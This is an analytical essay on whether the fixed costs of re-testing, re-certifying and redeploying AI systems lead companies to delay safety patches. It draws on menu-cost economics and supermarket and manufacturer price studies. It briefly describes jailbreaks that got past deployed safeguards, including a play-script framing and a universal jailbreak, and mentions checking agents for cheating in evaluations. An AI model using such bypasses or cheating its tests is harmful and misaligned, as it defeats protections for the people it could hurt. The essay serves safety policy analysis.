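# Re-testing costs and delayed safety patches: does the menu-cost model of sticky prices apply to deployed AI systems?

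## Safety patches, re-testing and the comparison with menu costs

In economics, a menu cost is a fixed cost that a firm pays each time it changes a price, whatever the size of the change. Economists use it to explain why firms keep prices the same after conditions change, since a firm does better to wait when changing the price would cost more than keeping the wrong one. A company that runs a public AI system can face a similar choice when someone reports a weakness in the system's safeguards. Even after engineers find a correction, the company has to test the system again, revise its documentation and release the new version carefully. If most of that work costs as much for a small correction as for a large one, the company has a reason to wait and correct several weaknesses at once. The question here is whether AI companies really behave this way, and whether the menu-cost model is a good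 guide to when they would.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model does not learn from its conversations with users. It changes only when the company releases an update, and a test result holds until then. The comparison with prices depends on this, because a system that learned continuously from its users would have no single moment of change to attach a fixed cost to.

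Around the weights the company builds a good deal else. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, sort those changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes:

- the system prompt, standing instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation;
- classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests on the way in or answers on the way out and can block them;
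- routing, the rules that settle which model answers a given request;
- tool access, meaning whether the model may search the web, run code or send a message.

The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot that the public sees and the programming interface (API) through which other businesses use the model.

The safety configuration is everything in this stack that limits harmful behaviour: the refusals trained into the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing and the tool permissions. It can vary a great deal while the weights stay the same. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with some of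 those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as the difference between the two. Routing was also part of the protection, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when a classifier on Fable 5 fired. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers run on every request and the company has kept adjusting the safeguards since launch.

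A safety patch is a change to the safety configuration of a system already in use, made to correct a known weakness. It can change any of the parts above, and which part it changes probably affects the cost. Adding a line to the system prompt or retraining a classifier leaves the model's weights alone, while retraining the model's own refusals changes them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing isolates the weights that hold safety behaviour from those that hold capability, so a company that changes the weights has reason to check much more than the behaviour it meant to correct.

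Real updates often combine several changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reconstructs the change history of an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. On 12 April 2026, its operator released a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large prompt rewrite together. On 16 July, it released another new model along with changes to routing and further cuts to the prompt. To estimate the cost of a single safety patch, analysts have to separate it from the other changes released with it.

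Some changes to a safety configuration loosen a safeguard that was too tight, so they are not safety patches. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier because it was blocking too many harmless questions, and cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. This change is still useful evidence of the work involved, because only the classifier changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that tell the classifier what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and then verified that it still caught harmful material.

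### Ship the fix now, or hold it

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that refuses to help anyone track another person's movements. A user reports that it readily helps if the request is written as a scene for a play. Within a few days, an engineer retrains the classifier that checks incoming requests, and it now catches requests written this way. The next planned release of the whole chatbot is six weeks away. The company can ship the new classifier now or hold it for that release.

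Shipping now begins with re-evaluation, which means running safety and capability tests again on the changed system. The tests check whether the classifier stops the play trick and close variants of it, whether the weaknesses the company corrected last spring are still corrected, and whether a drama student with an innocent plot about a stalker now gets refused. Next comes re-certification, the renewal of any approval or documentation that an outside rule or the company's own policy requires after a change. In this case it might involve a revised safety document and a committee's signature. Redeployment is the release of the changed system to users. A careful company does this in stages, perhaps starting with one user in a hundred, while someone watches for problems and the old classifier is kept ready to be restored.

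If the company holds the fix, it does all of this once, in six weeks, for the classifier and everything else in the release, and saves most of the cost of a separate round. Until then, anybody who knows the play trick can use it, and the risk falls on the people they want to track, most of whom are not the company's customers.

Each step has a counterpart in practice. Before releasing its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI ran regression tests, which check that earlier fixes still hold, against the jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards) it had already found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a new round of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and a rapid-response programme that runs around the clock. The regression tests and red-teaming preceded the launch of a new model, so they indicate what re-evaluation involves but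 not which parts a company repeats for a single patch. For documentation, Anthropic kept a change log in the system card covering Fable 5, the public document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. After changing how one safeguard behaved, the company revised its description, removed an outdated footnote and updated references elsewhere in the card.

The Fable 5 case includes nearly the whole sequence. Days after the model's launch on 9 June 2026, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and the model came back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company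 judged the reported bypass a borderline case because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

However, the episode is a poor test of the menu-cost idea. The government had imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic had suspended the model for all users, so no user could exploit the weakness while the company worked on it. Each day offline presumably cost Anthropic sales. The invented company has the opposite incentive, because its chatbot keeps earning money whether or not the patch ships.

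### The restaurant's old menu

Economists usually explain menu costs with the example of a restaurant. When the price of fish rises, the owner would like to charge a little more for it, but that requires new menus, and the printer charges the same whether one price changes or all of them do. If the rise is small, the owner keeps the old menu and accepts a thinner margin. Once enough prices are far enough out of line, the owner reprints the menu and changes several prices at once. N. Gregory Mankiw's encyclopedia entry on New Keynesian economics at Econlib also includes new catalogues and price lists for sales staff among these costs, which lead firms to change prices "intermittently rather than continuously".

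The menu-cost model becomes a hypothesis about AI companies if the safety configuration corresponds to the menu, the known weakness to the wrong price, and re-evaluation, re-certification and redeployment to the printer's bill. The hypothesis makes three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

1. **Each safety patch carries a large fixed cost.** The fixed update cost, K for short, is the part of the cost of re-evaluation, re-certification and redeployment that does not depend on how much the company changes. A high total bill would not establish the claim. If a rewritten rule is cheap to test and a retrained model expensive, the cost rises with the size of the change, and patching looks less like reprinting a menu.
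2. **Companies delay patches because of that cost.** Slow patching alone proves little, since engineering difficulty or plain inattention can also make it slow. The claim needs cases where a company had a working fix and held it back to save on K. It would also gain support if companies patched faster where K was lower, for weaknesses of similar gravity.
3. **The delay harms people more than it saves the company.** This sets the private loss, what the company itself loses by leaving the weakness in place, against the social loss, what everyone loses, the company included. For prices, Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, showed that keeping the old price can be the right choice for the firm and the wrong one for society.

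A company might patch within a day despite a large K because it fears bad press. Companies might also delay patches for months when K is trivial, in which case something else explains the delay. A delay could also be good for everyone. A hurried patch can break something that worked, and waiting a month to fix a minor weakness may do less harm to the public than an extra round of testing would cost the company.

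No published work appears to apply the menu-cost model to AI safety patches. The comparison, and the derivations that build on it, are an analysis made here. There are neighbours, though. The closest is the model in Zhang and Esposito, where a firm decides how often to evaluate an AI agent whose reliability drifts over time. Each batch of evaluations costs a fixed sum plus an amount per session reviewed. When sampling error is small, the best interval between batches comes out as

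h* = √(2c / κq)

where c is the cost of a batch, q is the rate at which reliability drifts, and κ is the weight of the losses that come from not knowing the agent's true state. If a batch becomes four times as expensive, the firm should evaluate half as often. That resembles menu-cost reasoning, but Zhang and Esposito take the logic from the economics of industrial quality control, and they attach the fixed cost to looking for faults. Repair in their model costs so much per unit of effort, with no fixed charge for making a change. The menu-cost hypothesis needs the fixed charge on the repair.

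A less closely related paper, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), weighs a fixed cost per retraining against a model's declining performance. The operator directly bears the loss of accuracy, whereas the harm from a safety weakness can fall on strangers. In the older literature on ordinary software, *Security Patch Management* models a vendor deciding when to release security patches and a client firm deciding when to install them, and looks for the schedule that is best for both together.

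### Other reasons for an outdated configuration

An old safety configuration still in service is not by itself evidence of a delayed patch. Identifying a delay requires knowing when the company learned of the weakness, when it had a working fix, and when it shipped that fix. Menu costs can explain only the time between having the fix and shipping it, and part of that time is spent on testing that the company is doing as fast as it can. Outsiders seldom know all three dates, partly because companies also make silent updates, which change a system's behaviour without public disclosure.

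Some weaknesses remain unpatched because no fix is known, and cheaper re-testing would not speed up a patch for them. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and says it aims to find and correct the major ones before malicious users can do harm with them. When it launched Fable 5, the company already knew that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would make the model respond as if it had no safeguards. It released the model anyway, with the stated aim of making any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used it at scale. However, a company can nearly always block every request on a topic, so "no fix" often means no fix that its users would accept.

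In other cases nobody at the company has noticed the fault. The company's own testing and an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours both missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, though the bounty was looking for universal jailbreaks and this was a narrow one. A company cannot postpone fixing a fault it doesn't know about, but it can save money by searching less often. The cost of evaluation then keeps weaknesses in place in a different way, which Zhang and Esposito's formula describes. A decision about how often to search calls for a different remedy from a decision to hold back a finished patch.

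In the last case, the customer has chosen the old version. Many businesses build products on a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that they can keep calling after newer ones appear. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five document an identifier that lets customers do this. Old versions can also remain available elsewhere after their maker stops offering them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer. The developer may have released a better configuration months earlier to every customer willing to switch. The provider may still be able to change a classifier that sits in front of the snapshot, so this explanation fits best where the correction is in the model's weights. The customer's reluctance may well come from a fixed cost too, that of re-testing its own product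 with a new model. But the customer pays that cost and decides to wait, so making re-evaluation cheaper for the AI company would not change the decision.

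## The menu-cost model and the measured cost of changing prices

In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, Mankiw argued that menu costs can matter for recessions even though they are small. Most economists had long doubted that such small costs could have much effect. But a firm deciding whether to change a price compares the menu cost with the extra profit from the new price, and that profit can be even smaller.

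### One firm after a fall in demand

Mankiw models a single monopoly firm that makes every unit at the same cost. The firm sets its price in advance, based on a forecast of total spending in the economy. Its costs and the prices its customers are willing to pay rise and fall in proportion to that spending. If the forecast is right, the firm's price is the most profitable one. If spending is lower than forecast, the firm's costs fall but its posted price stays the same, so the price is too high. The firm can cut it to the most profitable level if it pays a menu cost, which Mankiw calls z.

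A price cut brings the firm extra profitable sales but reduces its income from the units it would have sold anyway. The customers who buy the extra units also gain, because most of them would have paid somewhat more. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have paid and the actual price. The firm cuts its price only if the profit on the extra units, minus the income it gives up on the old ones, is more than the menu cost, z. The income the firm gives up is not a loss to society, because its customers keep the money. Society gains from the cut whenever the combined increase in profit and consumer surplus is more than z.

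Since the social gain from a price cut is always larger than the firm's private gain, the menu cost z can lie between them. The firm then keeps its old price even though a cut would have benefited society. The opposite mistake cannot happen after a fall in demand, because any cut that is profitable for the firm also benefits society.

The gap between the two gains depends on the size of the pricing error. The firm starts at the price that maximizes its profit, where the curve of profit against price is flat, so a small error loses it almost nothing. If the price is wrong by a proportion x, the firm loses roughly Bx² in profit, where B measures how sharply the curve bends. Economists call this a second-order loss.

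Even at the monopoly's most profitable price, social welfare is below its maximum, because the price exceeds the cost of production and some customers go without a product they value above that cost. If the monopoly charges more than its most profitable price, each additional lost sale adds about the same amount to this waste. The social loss is therefore roughly proportional to the pricing error x, which makes it first-order. Halving the error cuts the private loss to a quarter but the social loss only to half.

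Mankiw compared society's gain with the firm's own gain when a firm cuts its price after a 1% fall in demand, which is in the range of typical monetary shocks in the postwar United States. The ratio depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Society gains 23 times as much as the firm at an elasticity of ten, and over 200 times as much at an elasticity of two.

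His assumptions imply that a firm with sales of $1 million and a demand elasticity of ten gains about $430 by correcting its price, while society gains about $10,000. At an elasticity of two, society's gain is about the same, but the firm gains only $50 because its customers are less sensitive to price, so the error reduces its profit less. A menu cost of $500 would keep both firms from cutting their prices, and society would forgo about twenty times the menu cost each firm avoided.

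George Akerlof and Janet Yellen published a closely related argument in the same year, in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle*. Their firms are slow to adjust prices even when doing so costs nothing. They lose very little by this, because profit barely changes when a price is slightly off its best level. This makes the menu-cost model harder to test, because a firm avoiding menu costs and a firm not paying attention can leave a price unchanged for the same length of time.

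Mankiw concludes from the model that firms adjust their prices too little after a contraction in demand and too much after an expansion. After an expansion, the posted price is too low for the firm, but as long as it stays above cost, it brings output closer to the level that is best for society. A firm that pays the menu cost to raise its price therefore makes society worse off. A fixed cost of changing something leads to harmful delay only when the change would also have benefited people other than the one paying for it.

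### Can a one-time cost block a lasting gain?

In Mankiw's model, the firm compares the menu cost with a single period's profit. Nath and Stretcher (2005), who extend his model, object that a firm pays the menu cost once, while a correct price can bring in more profit in every later period. If the firm expects the fall in demand to last, it should compare the menu cost with the present value of all those gains. With a discount factor of 0.95, where a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now, the gains add up to 20 times the gain in one period.

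For the two firms with sales of $1 million per period, the private gain then rises from $430 to about $8,600, and from $50 to $1,000. A menu cost of $500 would no longer keep either firm from changing its price. Nath and Stretcher conclude that small menu costs may be unable to cause large business cycles when firms see a shock as permanent. If firms see it as temporary, Mankiw's result still holds and may even be stronger, because a firm that cut its price would have to pay the menu cost again to reverse the cut.

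The objection assumes that a corrected price stays correct. In most markets, costs and demand keep changing, so a corrected price will soon be wrong again, and an error may disappear without any action by the firm. Both reduce the value of a correction, so the firm can reasonably wait for a larger error before paying to change the price.

In a dynamic version of the model, let x now be the gap between the firm's price and its most profitable price, as a proportion. Until the firm resets its price, the gap wanders at random, up as often as down, with a variance of s² per period. The firm loses Bx² per period, as before. At any time it can pay a fixed cost K (Mankiw's z) to return the gap to zero. Its best policy is to do nothing while the gap lies between −a and a, and to reset the price when the gap reaches either edge. This range, whose half-width is a, is called the inaction band. In general,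 an inaction band is the range of error within which a decision-maker facing a fixed cost does better to change nothing.

The derivation starts with the average wait between price changes. Suppose the gap is x and takes a small random step e. On average, (x + e)² is larger than x² by the variance of the step, because the term 2xe averages out to zero. The squared gap therefore grows by an average of s² per period. It starts at zero and must reach a² before the price changes, so the mean wait is a²/s².

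The same method, applied to the fourth power of the gap, gives the average loss during the wait. If the steps are small enough to ignore their higher powers, (x + e)⁴ exceeds x⁴ on average by 6x² times the variance of the step, s². The fourth power grows from zero to a⁴ during one wait, so the squared gaps add up, on average, to a⁴/(6s²). Dividing by the length of the wait gives an average squared gap of a²/6.

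The firm pays K once per wait and loses B times the average squared gap in every period, so its average cost per period is

Ks²/a² + Ba²/6

A wider band makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two terms are equal, which happens when a⁴ = 6Ks²/B. This gives

a = (6Ks²/B)^(1/4)

mean wait = a²/s² = √(6K/B) / s

The derivation ignores discounting. Alvarez and Lippi (2012), in *Price Setting with Menu Cost for Multi-Product Firms*, include discounting and solve the problem for any number of products. They show that for one product, the exact answer approaches this formula when the fixed cost or the interest rate is small. They trace the formula to Robert Barro, who derived it without discounting in 1972, and to Dixit (1991), who obtained it as an approximation with discounting in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*.

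The band varies with the fourth root of K, so it is not very sensitive to the cost of changing prices. If K falls to a sixteenth of its level, the band halves and the mean wait falls to a quarter. The formula also implies that a firm whose best price is more volatile tolerates larger pricing errors but still changes its price more often. If s doubles, the band widens by about 40% and the mean wait halves.

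In one of Alvarez and Lippi's numerical examples, a price that is 10% wrong reduces profit by 20% for as long as it lasts (B = 20), the best price moves with a standard deviation of 15% a year, and changing the price costs 4% of a year's profit. For a firm with one product, the band then runs from about 13% too low to 13% too high, and the mean wait between price changes is about nine months. Cutting the cost of a change to 0.25% of a year's profit narrows the band to about 6% on either side and shortens the wait to a little over two months.

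These numbers also provide a reply to Nath and Stretcher. Suppose the price is 10% wrong. If nothing else would ever change, correcting it would be worth 20% of a year's profit every year, or four years' profit in present value at their discount factor, and no realistic menu cost would be large enough to prevent the correction. But if the best price keeps changing unpredictably, the formula implies that a fixed cost of only 1.5% of a year's profit is enough to make it better to leave the error alone. The cost needed to keep an error in place is proportional to the square of the error in Mankiw's one-period comparison and to its fourth power in the dynamic model, so for small errors it is far lower in the dynamic model. Dixit describes inertia under ongoing uncertainty as "two orders of magnitude larger" than under Mankiw's assumptions or those of Akerlof and Yellen.

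However, the reply depends on the wandering. As s approaches zero, the band shrinks until only a small remainder due to discounting is left, and the objection is then correct. A firm that knows its error is permanent and expects no new ones should pay the one-time cost immediately, unless the error is trivial.

The error can also grow steadily in one direction. Under constant inflation, for example, a fixed price falls every year in real terms. Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss analysed this case in 1977. With inflation at a rate m, no discounting and no random shocks, a firm with the same quadratic loss does best to set each new price somewhat too high and change it once inflation has made it too low by the same amount. The interval between changes is then (6K/Bm²)^(1/3). At 3% inflation, and with the values of B and K from the example above, this is about two years and five months. The firm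 knows that the error will not correct itself, but it still waits because a new price would also go out of date.

### Large errors first, or whatever is due

A firm that follows the band rule changes its price when the error is large enough, which is called state-dependent adjustment. The alternative is time-dependent adjustment, where the firm changes its price on a schedule, whatever the error. Much of modern monetary economics uses a version of the time-dependent rule that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, in which each firm can change its price only at random moments, so it chooses how far to move the price but not when. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) describes Calvo's assumption as mathematically convenient but arguably unrealistic, and the menu-cost model as the natural alternative, though "notoriously less tractable".

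The choice between these models matters because of an effect called selection. Under a menu cost, the prices that change are the ones furthest from their best level. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber showed in 1987 how strong this effect can be. For example, say a hundred shops have prices spread evenly between exactly right and 10% too low, and each shop raises its price by 10% when it reaches the bottom of that range. If the money supply then grows by 1%, every shop's best price rises by 1%. About ten shops reach the limit and raise their prices by 10%, while the other ninety do nothing. The average price rises by 1%, so the price level adjusts as completely as if every shop had raised its price by 1%.

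Caplin and Spulber's example leaves out too much to match real data. In *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, Golosov and Lucas (2007) built a more realistic model with the same effect and fitted it to American price records. Inflation in those records averaged about 2.5% a year, sellers changed about 22% of prices each month, and the average increase was 9.5%. Inflation alone would not make firms raise prices by so much at a time, so Golosov and Lucas added shocks to each firm's own productivity.

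In Golosov and Lucas's simulations, an increase in the money supply had small and short-lived effects on output. The firms with the lowest prices responded first, with large increases, and some firms that had been about to cut their prices waited. When Golosov and Lucas replaced the menu cost with Calvo's random timing, the effects were much larger and lasted longer, because many of the firms that got a chance to change their price were already close to the right one. Caballero and Engel (2007), in *Price stickiness in Ss models*, note that the link between infrequent price changes and a slow response of the general price level ranges from one-to-one in Calvo's model to nonexistent in Caplin and Spulber's.

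A firm under a menu cost leaves many small errors alone and corrects the large ones, so rare changes are poor evidence that its uncorrected errors are serious. By contrast, a firm that acts only on fixed dates can leave a very large error in place if the error arises just after one of them.

Real firms can combine the two rules. Laurence Ball and Mankiw modelled firms that revise their prices at regular intervals, such as once a year, and can make a special change in between by paying a small menu cost. *Price Stickiness and Inflation*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that in this model a firm waits for the next regular date after a small shock and makes a special change only if the shock is large relative to the menu cost.

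Sharing the cost across many products also makes the rules more alike. Alvarez and Lippi find that a firm that can change all of its prices for one payment should do so when the sum of its squared pricing errors reaches a limit. One large error or many moderate ones can trigger a round of changes. The firm then also corrects prices that were only slightly wrong, since doing so costs nothing extra. With very many products, the random movements of individual prices average out and the total error grows at an almost constant rate. The firm therefore changes its prices at nearly regular intervals, even though it is still responding to its errors.

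Alvarez and Lippi compare two assumptions about such a shared cost. In one, the cost is the same however many products the firm sells, like the printer's charge for a restaurant menu. In the other, it rises in proportion to the number of products. They set both versions to match American firms with two products, then compare them with data that Saroj Bhattarai and Raphael Schoenle collected on firms with different numbers of products. The table gives the number of price changes per year.

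| Number of products | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: same cost for any number | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 17 |
| Model: cost proportional to number | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| American firms | – | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | – |

The American figures are much closer to the proportional version. A restaurant menu seems to be the wrong analogy for these firms, because changing ten prices costs them much more than changing one.

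### Stopwatches in the supermarket

Until the 1990s, economists had hardly any direct measurements of menu costs. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) used detailed records from five large American supermarket chains, where observers had timed staff with stopwatches in 1991 and 1992. At the four chains that put price tags only on the shelves, changing prices cost an average of $105,887 per store per year, or $0.52 per change. This was 0.70% of revenue, but about 35% of net profit because supermarkets have thin margins.

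Labour made up about 70% of the cost of changing prices. The cost of mistakes, such as refunds to customers who found the wrong price at the till, made up another 19%, and printing and delivering the price tags less than 6%. In the one chain for which Levy and colleagues give a full breakdown, staff spent about 40 hours a week per store finding products and replacing their tags, and another 40 hours checking that the new tags were right.

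Levy and colleagues found little sign that a large price change costs more to carry out than a small one. In that respect the cost is fixed, as the model requires. But the total cost rises with the number of prices changed, because staff repeat most of the steps for every tag. Levy and colleagues estimate that this relationship is roughly linear up to about 5,000 changes per store per week, which agrees with the pattern in Alvarez and Lippi's table. A supermarket therefore saves little by waiting to change many prices at once.

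The fifth chain operated in a state with an item-pricing law, which required a price tag on every can and packet as well as on the shelf. Each change there cost $1.33, and the chain changed 6.3% of its prices in an average week, compared with 15.6% at the other four. The cost per change is a yearly total divided by the number of changes, so a chain that changed prices rarely for some other reason would also look more expensive, because it would spread overheads such as supervision over fewer changes. This does not explain much of the difference, however. Based on figures from Levy and colleagues, the labour of replacing price tags alone cost about 65 cents per change under the law and 26 cents elsewhere, a ratio of two and a half to one.

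The formula predicts the direction of the response better than its size. Since the mean wait grows with the square root of the fixed cost, a cost two and a half times as high should make the wait about 60% longer. The chain under the law changed its prices two and a half times less often, so its mean wait was 150% longer. The stores were in different states and may have differed in other ways, and a supermarket may run fewer temporary promotions when each one requires new stickers on every packet.

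A comparison within the fifth chain avoids some of these problems. The law exempted 400 of its products, and in an average week the chain changed the prices of 21% of them, more than three times the rate for products under the law. Both groups had the same managers, accounting system and competitors. The exempt products' prices may have changed more often even without the exemption, but Levy and colleagues reasonably describe the contrast as almost a natural experiment.

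Three of the chains also reported how often they left a price unchanged after their own costs rose. In an average week, costs rose on 860 to 1,693 products, and the chains held back 22% to 34% of the price increases they wanted to make because changing the price cost more than it was worth. The menu-cost model describes this behaviour, although the evidence comes from the chains' own account of their reasons.

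All of these measurements come from a company that sold electronic shelf labels, which would have removed most of the cost, so it had a clear interest in finding that paper tags were expensive. Levy and colleagues defend the figures by noting that supermarket employees took part in the measurement, and that managers supplied the wage rates and found the results similar to their own studies. The researchers also left out items they suspected of being inflated, such as lost goodwill. These are good reasons to trust the figures as approximations. The most persuasive result, that stores changed the prices of exempt products more often, depends on counting price changes, so exaggerated costs could not have produced it.

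Yearly spending on price changes doesn't show how expensive each change is, because a firm can respond to a higher cost per change by making fewer changes. The chain under the law did this, so it spent $109,036 per store, only 3% more than the average of the other chains.

Even in these stores, prices changed often. Most changes followed a weekly timetable, and one chain made over 96% of its changes on Sunday and Monday nights. The date of a change was therefore time-dependent, while the choice of products probably depended on costs and competitors. Levy and colleagues attribute the frequent changes to fierce competition, which makes a wrong price expensive, and suggest that menu costs of the same size would deter more price changes in less competitive markets.

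### A manufacturer's pricing season

Price tags are an unusually simple case. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues (2004), in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment*, studied an American manufacturer that sells about 8,000 parts for maintaining machinery. To measure what the company spent on changing prices, they interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, read internal documents and estimated the hours each task took. In 1997, changing prices cost the company about $1.2 million, or 1.22% of revenue. Printing and distributing the price lists, the menu cost in the literal sense, made up 3.57% of that. The time managers spent gathering information, deciding and explaining the decision to the sales force made up 23.03%. The remaining 73.40% was the cost of dealing with customers, mostly telling them about the new prices and negotiating with those who objected.

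Each price change also cost far more than in a supermarket, between $23 and $122 depending on how one counts individually negotiated prices. However, some of the spending on customers is hard to classify. A salesperson's flight to defend a price increase, for example, is partly a cost of changing the price and partly a cost of ordinary bargaining over who gets the money.

The composition matters because the menu-cost model assumes that a price change costs the same whatever its size. Printing a price list fits that assumption, but the larger costs, those of managers' time and of dealing with customers, rose more than proportionally with the size of the change. One year, when the company planned large changes, seven people spent three days debating the strategy before the season began. The next year the changes were small, and three people settled the strategy without much argument. Large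 increases also involved more senior managers and led more customers to complain and ask for discounts.

If the cost of a price change rises with the square of its size, two increases of 5% cost half as much together as one of 10%, so a firm does better to raise its price gradually. Under a fixed cost, the two small increases would cost twice as much as the large one, so the firm would do better to wait. Zbaracki and colleagues saw some of the gradual behaviour in pricing managers, who often felt that a large change wasn't worth the fight and proposed a smaller one.

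But the company changed its list prices only once during the year, after a "pricing season" that lasted for months, instead of adjusting them gradually. This is probably partly because some of the managers' work was a fixed cost too. Between January and July, before the season started, staff spent about $95,000 worth of time collecting data on competitors, customers and costs. Zbaracki and colleagues believe that the company would have had to repeat most of the managerial steps if it had changed its prices twice a year. Fixed costs therefore include more than physical costs, and a large part of a firm's fixed cost may be hidden in the time of salaried employees.

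The company also, in effect, tested the literal menu cost. Every month it printed and mailed a supplementary price list to introduce new products and correct errors. It could have changed any of its other prices on that list at no extra printing or postage cost, but it never did, even when costs or demand had changed considerably. Free printing and postage made no difference because the company was avoiding the cost of deciding on new prices and defending them.

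The most expensive delay concerned exports. The company sold American-made parts in a foreign country whose currency was losing value, so each sale brought in fewer dollars. The dollar rose by more than 11% before managers considered responding, and they added a surcharge only after a further loss of 5%. A pricing analyst explained that it had been "too costly to open the doors to negotiation" with the foreign customers. The company accepted a growing loss for a long time and then corrected it in one step, as a firm with an inaction band would, although printing costs did not cause the delay.

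Zbaracki and colleagues studied only one company, and its cost shares may not hold elsewhere. Even so, researchers should measure more than printing and postage, which made up less than 5% of the company's cost of changing prices. They should also separate fixed costs from variable ones, because treating the whole $1.2 million as fixed would overstate the fixed cost. The cost of changing a deployed AI system should be divided in the same way.

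## What it costs to change a deployed AI system

AI companies publish a good deal about how they test new models, but none appears to have published the cost of a single safety patch. Most of the available figures come from model launches, which involve more testing, so they give a rough upper limit for a patch. It is harder to judge how much of the work a company has to repeat after a small change. The fixed update cost, K, covers only what happens once a fix exists, so it excludes the cost of making the fix.

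### Three thousand test requests

The company in the earlier example, whose chatbot refuses to help anyone track another person, has retrained its classifier. It wants to be 95% confident that the new version misses fewer than one in a thousand of the requests it should block. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance that the classifier would block n random such requests in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so the company needs about 3,000 test requests without a failure.

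That number depends on how rare a failure the company wants to rule out and how sure it wants to be. It doesn't depend on how much the engineers changed, so a small edit needs as many test requests as a complete retraining. To this extent automated testing is a fixed cost of the kind the menu-cost model requires. (The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, while attackers look for requests that nobody thought to test.)

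At one cent for each short question and answer, the test's 3,000 runs would cost $30. Testing an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, costs far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,500.

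The $40,000 covered a single pass by nine models through nine sets of tasks. One pass isn't very informative, because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. On one set of customer-service tasks, the success rate fell from 60% on a single try to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Eight passes through all nine sets would cost about $36,000 per model.

The hardest tests use much more computing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one, the model had ten attempts to break into a simulated company network and could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt. Hugging Face lists prices between $0.10 and $15 per million tokens read, depending on the model. At those prices, ten full attempts would cost between $100 and $15,000,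 and more if the model writes a lot. A company that tests its own model spends less because it pays for the hardware rather than the list price.

Staff time probably delays these tests more than money does. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, makes about 1,000 runs for each model it evaluates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, choose the software that lets it use tools, restart runs when the equipment breaks, and check by hand whether the model cheated. If a company patched a model that METR had already tested, staff could reuse much of the preparation, but they would have to restart broken runs and check for cheating again.

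### Experts who attack the system

Regression tests cover known attacks, so companies also pay experts to find new ones by attacking the system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the red-teaming of GPT-5 took about 5,000 hours, according to SC Media. That is two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and would cost $1 million at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. Even so, at least three groups of researchers reported jailbreaks of the model.

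A patch to one classifier needs less than 5,000 hours of red-teaming, but it is hard to say how much less, because a search for unknown attacks has no natural end and the company has to decide when to stop. An AI company therefore largely sets its own testing bill, unlike a restaurant owner, who has to accept the printer's price. If K seems too high, the company can wait and patch several weaknesses together, as the menu-cost model predicts, or it can patch now and test less.

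The launch of GPT-5.5 shows that much of this re-testing is optional. Before the launch, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that drew harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI relied instead on other outside red-teamers, whose confirmed high-severity jailbreaks all failed against the launch version. It released the model without a repeat test by AISI, though one would have been valuable.

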